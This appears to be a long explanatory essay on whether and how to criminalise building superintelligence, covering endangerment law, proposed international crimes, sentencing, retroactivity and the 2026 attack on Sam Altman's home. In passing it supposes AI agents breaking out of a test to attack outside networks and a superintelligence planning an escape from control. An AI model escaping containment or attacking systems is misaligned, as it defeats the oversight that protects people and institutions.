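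Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly be devastated unless it changes in certain ways. To guard against destructive individuals, the state would need to be able to stop nearly all of them before they acted. Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings, and if something looks suspicious, an officer watches and decides what to do. He did not recommend building this, and he warned that it could help a despot stay in power. But he argued that if the hypothesis is true, refusing all such surveillance also has terrible consequences.

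Governments do misuse much weaker powers. In 2008 Poole Borough Council, in the south of England, followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It used surveillance powers from a law best known for fighting terrorism and serious crime, and a tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. ControlAI's draft tries to prevent such misuse by allowing officials to use the information they collect only to enforce the act. This rule is useful, but a later Parliament could change it once the system was running.

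Building superintelligence would probably take thousands of chips from a handful of factories, so it does not yet fit Bostrom's example of the easy bomb. Scott Alexander argues that a government could therefore track chips without watching everyone. This is the best reply to the fear of a surveillance state, but it would fail if better algorithms let people do dangerous training on home computers. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring research as well, which would make that less likely but would require watching thousands of scientists now.

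Critics also fear that the system would concentrate power in the governments that run it. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse central registers of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is a century away have more immediate reason to worry about the registers. The rules should at least bind the state that enforces them, as ControlAI's bans would, since a government that stopped everyone else's development and secretly continued its own would be more powerful than any company.

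Established companies would gain too. The draft treaty spares existing models, so these companies could keep selling their largest ones, while a start-up could not legally train a rival of the same size. Models with public weights would provide some competition, but the best private ones would keep their lead while the treaty lasted, possibly for decades. Governments could limit that advantage by regulating prices or making the owners license their models to competitors.

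## Whether it is just to imprison people for creating a risk

A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, and few people think that unjust. Criminal law punishes many acts that endanger others without hurting them, so the lack of a victim does not by itself make it unjust to imprison AI developers. Whether prison would be just depends on how well prosecutors can establish the danger, how much each developer contributed to it and what the developer knew.

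### Endangerment offences

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) contains two offences that might apply to AI. The institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and 34 states had drawn on it by 1983. Under section 211.2, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Section 220.2 covers catastrophes such as explosions, floods, collapsing buildings and releases of poison gas. Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Recklessly creating the risk of one is a misdemeanour, as is reckless endangerment, both punishable by up to one year.

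The *Model Penal Code*, as reproduced by the UMKC School of Law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the act. Someone who risks a stranger's life for fun, with a 10% chance of killing them, is therefore reckless, but a surgeon who takes the same chance to save a dying patient is not.

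Some states punish risking a catastrophe more severely than the code does. In Pennsylvania it is a third-degree felony, according to FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, and such felonies carry up to seven years in prison. ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises a case in which the defendants poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a public water supply. The court upheld their convictions without proof of actual harm, and considered it irrelevant that the government had contained much of the pollution. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not escape conviction merely because somebody stopped its system in time.

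England has no general offence of endangerment, but it has many specific ones. Employers must protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction for failing to control bacteria in its cooling system that cause legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors only had to show a possibility of danger, not that any bacteria had reached the street. Directors who consent to such a breach can go to prison for up to two years. Arson that endangers life carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, even if no one is hurt.

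### Prosecuting an AI developer under existing law

An American prosecutor would probably have the best chance of a conviction in New Jersey. The state's standard jury instruction, New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), requires a risk of serious injury to at least five people, or of comparable damage to buildings, and does not limit how the defendant creates that risk. The Model Penal Code requires "dangerous means" such as fire or explosives. A defence lawyer would argue that software is nothing like these, although the code's list ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage".

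Suppose a prosecutor charged the head of an AI company over the training of a current frontier model. If the defendant had told interviewers that AI might kill everyone, awareness of a risk would be unusually easy to prove, but it would be much harder to prove that this particular model created a substantial risk. Most estimates of extinction risk concern systems that nobody has built, and the forecasters who debated the question for weeks still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. A jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and such disagreement among qualified witnesses is a reason for doubt. The defendant would also argue that the training was not a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour, because the federal government encouraged the work and rival companies were doing the same.

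Prosecutors would have a better chance with a charge over a specific accident. Suppose a company's agents broke out of a test and attacked outside networks, and a manager then ran them again with the same safeguards. The manager would be ignoring a risk that had already led to an attack. The prosecutor would still have to show that the agents endangered people or buildings and not only data, for instance because they could reach a hospital's equipment. The Model Penal Code also makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly fail to take reasonable measures against a catastrophe that one's own act threatens to cause. A manager who learned that a system was out of control and told nobody could commit that offence even if building the system had been reasonable.

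Such a prosecution would hardly be possible in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American companies, have their headquarters in San Francisco. The state never enacted the code drafted there under the institute's influence, and it has no general offence of reckless endangerment. Even in New Jersey, the ordinary form of the offence carries at most 18 months in prison. A legislature that wants to imprison developers for 20 years therefore has to create a new crime.

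### Postericide

In *Endangering humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She considers humanity near extinction when an extinction mechanism is under way, meaning a process that would kill everyone if it continued. A person commits postericide by starting or worsening such a process, even if humanity survives.

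McKinnon speaks of near extinction to avoid a philosophical dispute about why the end of the species would be bad. Derek Parfit thought it would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of humanity, because all future people and their achievements would be lost. Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do now would lose its value for them if they knew nobody would live after them. McKinnon doubts that international courts could base a crime on either idea. She relies instead on human security, which means that people have what they need to live and can count on keeping it. A society close to extinction would lose that security on an enormous scale, and protecting people from such losses is already a purpose of international criminal law.

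This reasoning applies better to slow disasters than to sudden ones. Climate collapse could leave people hungry and frightened for generations, whereas a superintelligence might kill everyone within a day. McKinnon could answer that people who are about to die have no security, whether or not they know it. But a sudden extinction would not involve the long misery that makes her argument persuasive for climate change.

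She compares postericide with drunk driving. A prosecutor has to show only that the driver was over the limit, not that the particular journey was dangerous. Legislators set that limit using statistics on how often drivers kill people at different blood alcohol levels. The US bill's threshold of 10^25 operations works like an alcohol limit, but no such statistics exist for AI, so nobody can say how many deaths a training run of that size causes on average.

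McKinnon also adopts a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when people should act against a danger without knowing its exact probability. The possible loss must be massive, and the cost of preventing it must not be excessive. People must also understand how the loss would happen and see that the conditions for it are developing. Extinction would be a massive loss, but experts dispute whether they understand how AI would cause it. McKinnon herself lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than for global warming, and both of her detailed examples concern the climate. A reader could therefore agree that her proposed crime should exist and still doubt that AI developers commit it.

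A further difficulty is that, according to the legal philosopher Larry May, international crimes must normally target people as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority, whereas postericide threatens everyone. McKinnon rejects that requirement and prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman that widespread violations of basic rights are enough. This seems right, because it would be odd if endangering one nation could be an international crime but endangering all of them could not.

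Another objection comes from the debate over ecocide, a proposed international crime of severe environmental destruction. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* argues that adding ecocide to the International Criminal Court's statute would not, without wider changes, reach the legal persons mainly responsible. These are often companies, and the court tries only individuals. The same objection applies to postericide, because McKinnon expects that only organised groups such as states and multinational companies could commit it. She replies that nearly all international trials already hold individuals responsible for what groups do. But the court would have trouble trying the developers who matter most, because neither the United States nor China is a member.

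McKinnon admits that a new crime of postericide might weaken an already fragile system of international law, or lead powerful people to hide what they are doing. She does not say how courts should punish it. She values it partly because a trial would express humanity's condemnation. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she said that postericide "could capture the public moral imagination". Such condemnation requires a conviction, but not necessarily a long sentence.

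*International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes a narrower crime called omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Punishing omnicide would be easier to justify, since hardly anyone thinks people should be free to attempt it. But the crime would not cover AI developers who believe their systems will be safe.

### Nuclear weapons, germs and clones

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum sentence for building a superintelligence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is fair if "related to" covers helping somebody else's programme, since 20 years is the maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 832*. Common Dreams reported that Casar also called it the same penalty as for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation, which is wrong. The federal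 law reproduced by GovInfo sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for anyone who violates the ban on atomic weapons.

| Conduct | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Building an atomic weapon (US) | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme (US) | Up to 20 years |
| Operating a nuclear reactor without a licence (US) | Up to 10 years |
| Developing a biological weapon (US) | Up to life |
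| Possessing a germ or toxin with no peaceful justification (US) | Up to 10 years |
| Trying to bring about the birth of a cloned child (France) | Up to 30 years |
| Implanting a gene-edited human embryo (China, since 2021) | Up to 7 years |
| Building superintelligence (US bill) | Up to 20 years |
| Building superintelligence (ControlAI's draft) | Up to life |

The atomic bomb is a reasonable comparison for superintelligence if the sponsors are right about the danger. Advanced AI short of superintelligence is more like a nuclear reactor, which is useful and legal but requires permission. Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2272* gives a maximum of ten years for wilfully breaking the rules on reactor licences, far less than the minimum for building a bomb. According to its sponsors, the US bill has the same 20-year maximum for breaking the ban on superintelligence and for breaking the pause on advanced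 AI. A lower maximum for breaking the pause would fit their own comparison better.

Biological weapons law punishes dangerous uses of materials that also have good uses. Under section 175 of the federal criminal code, a scientist may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, so the crime depends largely on purpose. Under ControlAI's draft, a beneficial purpose is not a defence. This is reasonable for superintelligence, because a superintelligent system, unlike anthrax, could plan an escape and so might be dangerous whatever its owner wanted. The same reason does not apply to every improvement in a skill such as hacking, which companies also need to find faults in their own software.

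The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the evidence of danger. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, two bombs had already killed more than 100,000 people, so a prosecutor in a nuclear case does not need to persuade the jury that nuclear weapons kill. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and qualified people disagree about whether it would be dangerous at all.

Legislatures sometimes act before anyone has demonstrated a danger. France made reproductive cloning a crime in 2004, although no scientist had credibly claimed to have cloned a human being, and the penal code classes it among crimes against the human species. Legislators objected to cloning mainly as an affront to human dignity, and they did not have to show that a clone would hurt anyone. The law is therefore a more useful precedent for people who think it wrong in itself to create humanity's successors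 than for those who want a ban only because they expect superintelligence to kill.

China's three-year sentence for He Jiankui was comparatively lenient. No specific crime covered his editing of embryos, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China created a specific offence in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A state can therefore condemn a scientist for risking other people's lives without imprisoning him for decades. However, the danger was very different from the one attributed to AI, since nobody believed that gene-edited babies would cause human extinction.

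### Harm that depends on later choices

An engineer's work on making a model better at hacking would contribute to extinction only if other people kept developing the model, somebody turned it or a successor into a superintelligence, and the system escaped control. The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch called harms of this kind "remote" in an influential essay, *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). He argued that the state must weigh the gravity and likelihood of such harms against the value of the conduct, and that it must also be fair to blame the particular person for them. That is doubtful when the harm depends on what other people freely decide to do later.

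His objection is strong against ControlAI's plan to treat improvements in certain skills as steps towards superintelligence. It has little force against punishing someone who knowingly finishes a superintelligence and switches it on, because the system can then kill without any other person making a bad decision. The system itself would presumably have to make decisions, but the person who switched it on would still be responsible, just as a tiger's owner is responsible for what it does after he opens its cage.

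Supporters of early intervention can reply that waiting for the final step would be too late. McKinnon argues that institutions must be "well upstream" of dangers this serious. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two Oxford criminal lawyers, accept in *Preventive Justice* (2014) that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm before it happens. But they insist that offences designed to prevent harm must meet the same standards of fairness as other crimes. A government can meet its duty by using inspectors and licences at the early stages and keeping prison for later stages.

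The philosopher Douglas Husak proposed more exact conditions in *Overcriminalization* (2008), a book about how many American criminal laws lack a good justification. In his view, a law that punishes risk must:

- concern a substantial risk
- actually reduce that risk
- aim at a harm that the state could forbid people to cause directly
- convict only people who are to some degree culpable for that harm

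A ban on building superintelligence clearly satisfies the third condition, because the state may forbid people to kill everyone. Whether it satisfies the first depends on disputed estimates, and whether it satisfies the second depends partly on whether companies abroad would keep trying to build it. The fourth condition is the hardest for ControlAI's main offence to meet, because a developer who had no reason to think about superintelligence could be convicted. Requiring that defendants knew, or at least suspected, that their work could lead to superintelligence would solve much of the problem.

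### Blaming one person for the work of thousands

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and most of them could truthfully say that the company would have built it without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses a similar excuse in *Complicity* (2000). Thousands of Allied airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the fire would have been about as destructive if any one of them had stayed behind. If people were responsible only for the difference they make, hardly anyone would be responsible for the bombing. Kutz concludes that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own contribution changes nothing.

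His argument counters the claim that only the whole company can be guilty, and it covers only people who share the group's aim. Under the American Law Institute's code, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. A researcher who joined a company to help it build superintelligence might qualify, but a payroll clerk who only wanted a salary would not. The code is also fairly strict with executives, because it holds anyone who acts in a company's name as accountable as if they had acted for themselves. ControlAI's shared-responsibility clause, which requires no proof of intent, could cover the clerk as well.

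People who take part in a dangerous project can differ in how much blame they deserve. An airman could see what bombs did to a city, but faced severe punishment if he refused to fly. A senior AI researcher can resign and find another well-paid job within weeks, but may honestly believe that the project is safe. A fair law would let people avoid liability by leaving in time. The code frees accomplices from liability if they give the police a timely warning before the crime. An engineer who reported a forbidden training run before it started should have the same protection.

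### Developers who think they are reducing the risk

Some people work at AI companies because they fear extinction and expect to be more careful than whoever would replace them. Punishing them looks perverse, since they may be trying harder than anyone else to prevent the disaster.

A law based on recklessness might require awareness of the risk, as the Model Penal Code does. A developer who dismissed all talk of extinction as science fiction would then be innocent, while one who worried about it, said so publicly and took precautions might be guilty, even if both were running the same experiment. ControlAI's test avoids part of this problem, because a developer who unreasonably failed to consider the risk could also be convicted.

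A clear ban on particular conduct would apply to developers whether or not they believed their systems were safe. Drunk drivers often believe that they drive well, and some might be right, but the law does not let them test that belief on a public road. The case for such a rule is stronger for superintelligence, because one developer who was wrong about safety might be enough to kill everyone. Courts have taken a similar view of religious belief. In *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), California's Supreme Court let prosecutors charge a mother with manslaughter after she had treated her daughter's meningitis with prayer, although nobody doubted that she loved her child.

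Good intentions should still shorten a sentence. The American Law Institute's list of reasons for sparing a murderer from execution included the murderer's belief that the circumstances morally justified the killing. A developer who wanted to protect humanity deserves at least as much consideration. ControlAI's draft would let judges consider what an offender did to reduce the risk, but it does not specifically mention motive.

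### A life sentence for a tiny share

Suppose a court set punishments in proportion to expected deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk about 147 million times in 2018. About 10,500 people died in drunk-driving crashes that year, or roughly one for every 14,000 trips. In a world of 8 billion people, an engineer who adds a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction adds 8 expected deaths, the same number as about 112,000 drunk trips. If one trip deserved one day in jail, the engineer would deserve more than 300 years.

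The length of the sentence depends heavily on the assumptions. If there is a 95% chance that an equally good replacement would have done the same work, the sentence falls to about 15 years. If the whole project's risk is also the superforecasters' 0.38% rather than 10%, and the engineer's share shrinks in proportion, it falls further, to about seven months. This method gives a judge no way to choose between 300 years and seven months, so expected deaths cannot determine an individual's sentence, though they may help a legislature decide how seriously to take a danger.

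Existing law usually punishes people more for causing harm than for risking it, and more for intending harm than for ignoring the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, the maximum sentence for recklessly risking a catastrophe is a fifth of that for recklessly causing one. By that standard, imprisoning a reckless developer for 20 years or life would be extremely harsh.

Supporters have a good answer to part of this. The code can set a light penalty for creating a risk because a court can impose a heavier one if the disaster happens. After human extinction there would be no court, so the penalty for creating the risk has to reflect the full seriousness of the wrong. English law already allows life sentences for arson that endangers only a few people. But a maximum sentence is meant for the worst offenders. An executive who secretly completed a superintelligence after Parliament had banned it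 might deserve decades in prison. Under ControlAI's draft, an engineer whose software-repair model unexpectedly learned to hack could face the same maximum, which they would not deserve. A separate offence with a much lower maximum would be fairer for work on precursor skills.

Many criminal lawyers also hold that the state should use prison only as a last resort. A legislature could follow this principle by requiring a regulator to order a developer to stop a particular project before anyone could be prosecuted. The developer could challenge the order in court, and only someone who defied it would face prison. Prosecutors would not need to estimate the risk of extinction or debate the defendant's good intentions, because the crime would be defying a lawful order. ControlAI's suspension notices work roughly like this, with a maximum sentence of two years, but without an appeal.

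Under this approach, a regulator cannot stop a project that it does not know about. A long prison sentence for knowingly hiding a forbidden project would be easier to justify than one for the research itself, because someone who hides a project from inspectors knows that they are breaking the law and prevents anyone else from checking whether it is safe.

### Detention without a crime

The arguments so far concern punishment after a trial. Preventive detention means locking people up for what they might do, whether or not they have broken a law. For AI, it would mean detaining talented researchers merely because they could help to build superintelligence. Neither bill proposes this, nor does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would monitor such researchers but not imprison them. No serious author on AI appears to defend it.

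Some legal scholars defend preventive detention in other fields. Christopher Slobogin argued in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) that the state may detain dangerous people who cannot be deterred, including those who would commit serious crimes even if they were certain of severe punishment. Most AI researchers would presumably stop if their work became illegal, so his theory would not cover them. It might cover a fanatic determined to build superintelligence whatever the penalty, but the state could usually charge such a person with attempt or conspiracy as soon as they took practical steps.

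Ashworth and Zedner start from a presumption of harmlessness, under which the state should treat people as having no harmful intentions unless there is strong reason not to. They think the presumption could lose its force in exceptional cases, above all for someone who has already committed a serious violent offence. Mathematical ability falls far short of that standard. They also think the state should hold anyone detained under such an exception in conditions that are not meant as punishment.

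Courts are also unlikely to allow the indefinite detention of AI developers, since they have ruled against it even for suspected terrorists. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital merely because he might be dangerous, once he was no longer mentally ill. Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial after the attacks of September 2001. In 2004 the House of Lords declared the policy incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and Parliament replaced it with restrictions on what suspects could do.

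### Past work and named companies

The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive punishment, so a new law could not be used to imprison developers for AI models they built before it passed, as some people angry about those models want. The American ban also covers increasing the penalty for a crime after it was committed, as Justice Samuel Chase of the Supreme Court explained in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). A state therefore could not raise the maximum sentence for an earlier act of reckless endangerment from one year to 20.

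The European Convention's rule against retroactive punishment has an exception for acts that were already criminal under "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations". Its drafters had the Nazi war criminals in mind. Training a large language model was legal everywhere and many governments encouraged it, so prosecutors could not plausibly use that exception. Retroactive punishment would not serve the purpose of the proposed AI bans either, because the main argument for prison is deterrence, and punishment cannot deter a training run that has already finished.

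The US bill's ban on possession would not be retroactive. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia enforce its prohibition law against a man who had bought his alcohol legally before the state banned possession. Congress could likewise require companies to delete models they had trained lawfully. Fairness would require giving them time to comply and a clear way to find out which models the law covered.

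Congress also could not pass a law sending the heads of particular companies to prison. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named people or an easily identified group without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the ban to a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as union officials. The Court said Congress could set a general rule but had to let the courts decide who had broken it. A law that made AI research a crime only for former employees of OpenAI would probably fail for the same reason.

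Congress has more freedom to restrict a named company than to punish it. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected TikTok's claim that a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app was a bill of attainder, because the judges considered the law a national security measure rather than a punishment. A law ordering OpenAI to pause training might survive on similar grounds. The same argument could not justify a law that jailed OpenAI's executives, because prison is the clearest example of punishment.

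The British Parliament has no such constitutional limit and could in theory pass an act of attainder. The courts could only declare the act incompatible with the European Convention's guarantee of a fair trial. Neither of the 2026 bills would do anything similar.

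## Attacks on AI developers and the dispute over what encourages them

Criminal law offers nothing to someone who wants today's AI developers punished for work they have already done. Critics of the extinction argument worry about what such a person might do instead. If developers are about to kill everyone, they say, violence against them looks like self-defence, so people who spread the argument invite attacks. As a syllogism, the reasoning they fear is:

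1. People may use force against someone who is about to kill others.
2. AI developers are about to kill everyone.
3. Therefore, people may use force against AI developers.

The first line leaves out conditions that both the law and ordinary morality impose. The force must be able to prevent the killing, and there must be no safer way to prevent it, such as calling the police. Anyone who accepts the conclusion must therefore believe that attacking a developer would prevent extinction and that no lawful way to prevent it remains. They must also believe that what people may do depends only on expected deaths, so that no rule against killing can outweigh them.

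Supporters of a ban on superintelligence still have lawful means to pursue one. Legislators in two countries introduced bills to ban it in September 2026, and if those bills fail, supporters can elect other people and try again. Expected deaths cannot justify an attack either, because nobody can reliably say how many deaths, if any, a single engineer causes. After an attack in April 2026, Yudkowsky addressed whether violence could prevent extinction at all.

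### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to an FBI agent's affidavit (Villalobos, 2026, *Criminal Complaint*).

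According to the affidavit, officers found a document on Moreno-Gama that he had apparently written, part of which concerned "our impending extinction". Villalobos reports that in it Moreno-Gama claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman and wrote that he must "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors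 charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other crimes. The state charges carry 19 years to life, and he pleaded not guilty to them in May, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, denies that he wanted to hurt anyone. She called the case "a property crime, at best" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*) and said her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. In July she said he had acute psychosis at the time. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had decided whether he carried out the attack or what he intended.

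If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is poor evidence of how a reasonable person would act on the extinction argument. But if Moreno-Gama wrote the document, his fear of AI helped determine whom he attacked, whatever his state of mind.

Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* that gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the fire. Counting that shooting as an attack over fears of extinction would require evidence of the motive.

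An earlier scare involved Stop AI, a small Californian group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI. In late 2025, San Francisco police warned that one of its members, a 27-year-old man, might be a violent threat to OpenAI, and he disappeared. Stop AI said at the time that he had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. He is not known to have attacked any AI company.

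### The trial of a Stop AI protester

Stop AI's own protests break the law without violence. On 22 February 2025, several members chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

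Kaufmyn argued that she had acted out of necessity. California's standard jury instruction on this defence includes much the same conditions that the syllogism leaves out. A defendant must prove, among other things, that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary.

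A lawyer for a Stop AI activist tried after blockading OpenAI's headquarters sought to make Sam Altman testify to show the danger of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, did testify for her. The jury rejected her necessity defence and convicted her on all four counts in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*.

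Kaufmyn's lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of the First Amendment. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve about seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). She entered jail on 14 August.

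Her conviction does not show that the jurors thought AI was safe, because they could have accepted everything Russell told them and still decided that she could have protested legally on the pavement. Some American courts would not have let them consider the necessity defence at all. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled on protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse breaking a law that is not the target of the protest, partly because Congress can always change the policy and a sit-in is unlikely to do so. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling.

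Courts are even stricter with people who kill. In 1994 Paul Hill, an anti-abortion activist in Florida, shot and killed an abortion doctor and the doctor's volunteer escort. His reasoning had the same form as the syllogism about AI, with unborn children in place of humanity. The judge did not let him argue that the killings were justified, and the state executed him in 2003.

### Yudkowsky's case for law and against private violence

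Three days after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. He accepts that a ban on superintelligence rests on force, since the state eventually uses force against anyone who keeps defying the ban. But he thinks lawful force differs from private violence because people can predict and avoid it. Altman could avoid punishment under a ban by not building superintelligence, but nothing he did could reliably protect him from strangers who had each decided for themselves what he deserved.

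Yudkowsky then argues that private violence could not prevent extinction. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his company down, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips instead. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He says a ban therefore has to bind every potential replacement worldwide, and no private attacker can impose one. He compares violence against developers to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

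By the same standard, however, neither of the 2026 bills would be enough, because each applies mainly to one country. Yudkowsky says he told people planning a national halt to data centres, apparently the sponsors of Sanders's moratorium, that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He can support national laws as steps towards a treaty, but his argument gives little reason to expect much from them alone.

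Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force is also not entirely clear. One commenter on the essay objected that states can be unpredictable and that private groups sometimes defend the law against them, as Parliament claimed to do when it fought Charles I in the English Civil War. The objection is fair for tyrannies, but people in Britain and the United States who fear AI can still vote, sue and campaign. The air strikes that Yudkowsky would allow against a rogue data centre are a harder case, because the government that built it could predict and avoid the attack, but a cleaner working there might not know what the building was for.

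A more serious weakness is that he argues against violence on the grounds that it would fail, a deliberate choice because moral appeals do not persuade everyone. Showing that one attack would achieve nothing does not answer somebody who hopes that many attacks would frighten researchers out of the field, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama called on others to act. That hope is unrealistic, because companies would hire guards, governments would protect a technology they consider vital, and politicians would hesitate to pass a ban that looked like a concession to terrorists. But a frightened person may misjudge this, and a plain rule against killing protects people even when the person tempted to break it has convinced himself that violence would work.

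Research on protest mostly supports Yudkowsky's claim that peaceful movements do better. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Most of them aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier, though, not to regulate an industry. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s is a closer comparison. He found that white voters living near non-violent protests led by Black Americans moved towards the Democrats, while those living near violent protests moved away. The shift away was probably large enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

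Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much to trust such studies. One who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests do not work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another suspected that historians undercount successful violent movements because those movements play down their violence after they win. Even if that is true of revolutions, it is no reason to think that burning an executive's gate would make a worldwide ban more likely.

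### Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

After the attack, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman was more restrained, calling anxiety about AI "justified" but asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", according to Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2026). Those who blame AI's critics argue that a speaker who accuses named people of preparing to kill everyone cannot cancel the effect by adding that nobody should hurt them.

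Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages that used either mildly violent metaphors, such as fighting for a cause, or neutral words. The violent metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Kalmoe measured attitudes, and very few people who express such support ever attack anyone. But campaigners against AI use much stronger metaphors. At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger urged people to take non-violent action. In the same speech he said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", and most people think they may fight back against someone who does that.

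The American dispute over abortion gives a rough idea of how often such beliefs lead to killing. Tens of millions of Americans have thought abortion morally wrong, and many call it murder. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has counted 11 murders by opponents of abortion since 1977, along with 42 bombings and about 200 arson attacks. Hardly anyone with this belief acts on it violently, but in a large movement even a tiny fraction can terrorise a profession. The movement against superintelligence is much smaller, so it has probably produced fewer potential attackers, but it may produce more as it grows.

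Supporters of a ban reply that a lawful route to it makes violence less likely, because it gives frightened people an alternative. The history of abortion loosely fits this claim. An opponent of abortion first murdered an American abortion doctor in March 1993, eight months after the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the right to abortion and four months after voters had elected a president who supported it. Anti-abortion activists therefore had good reason to think that lawful means were failing. But the timing of violence in one movement is weak evidence, and other explanations are possible. The attack on Altman's home does not settle the matter either, because it happened five months before legislators introduced the bills to ban superintelligence.

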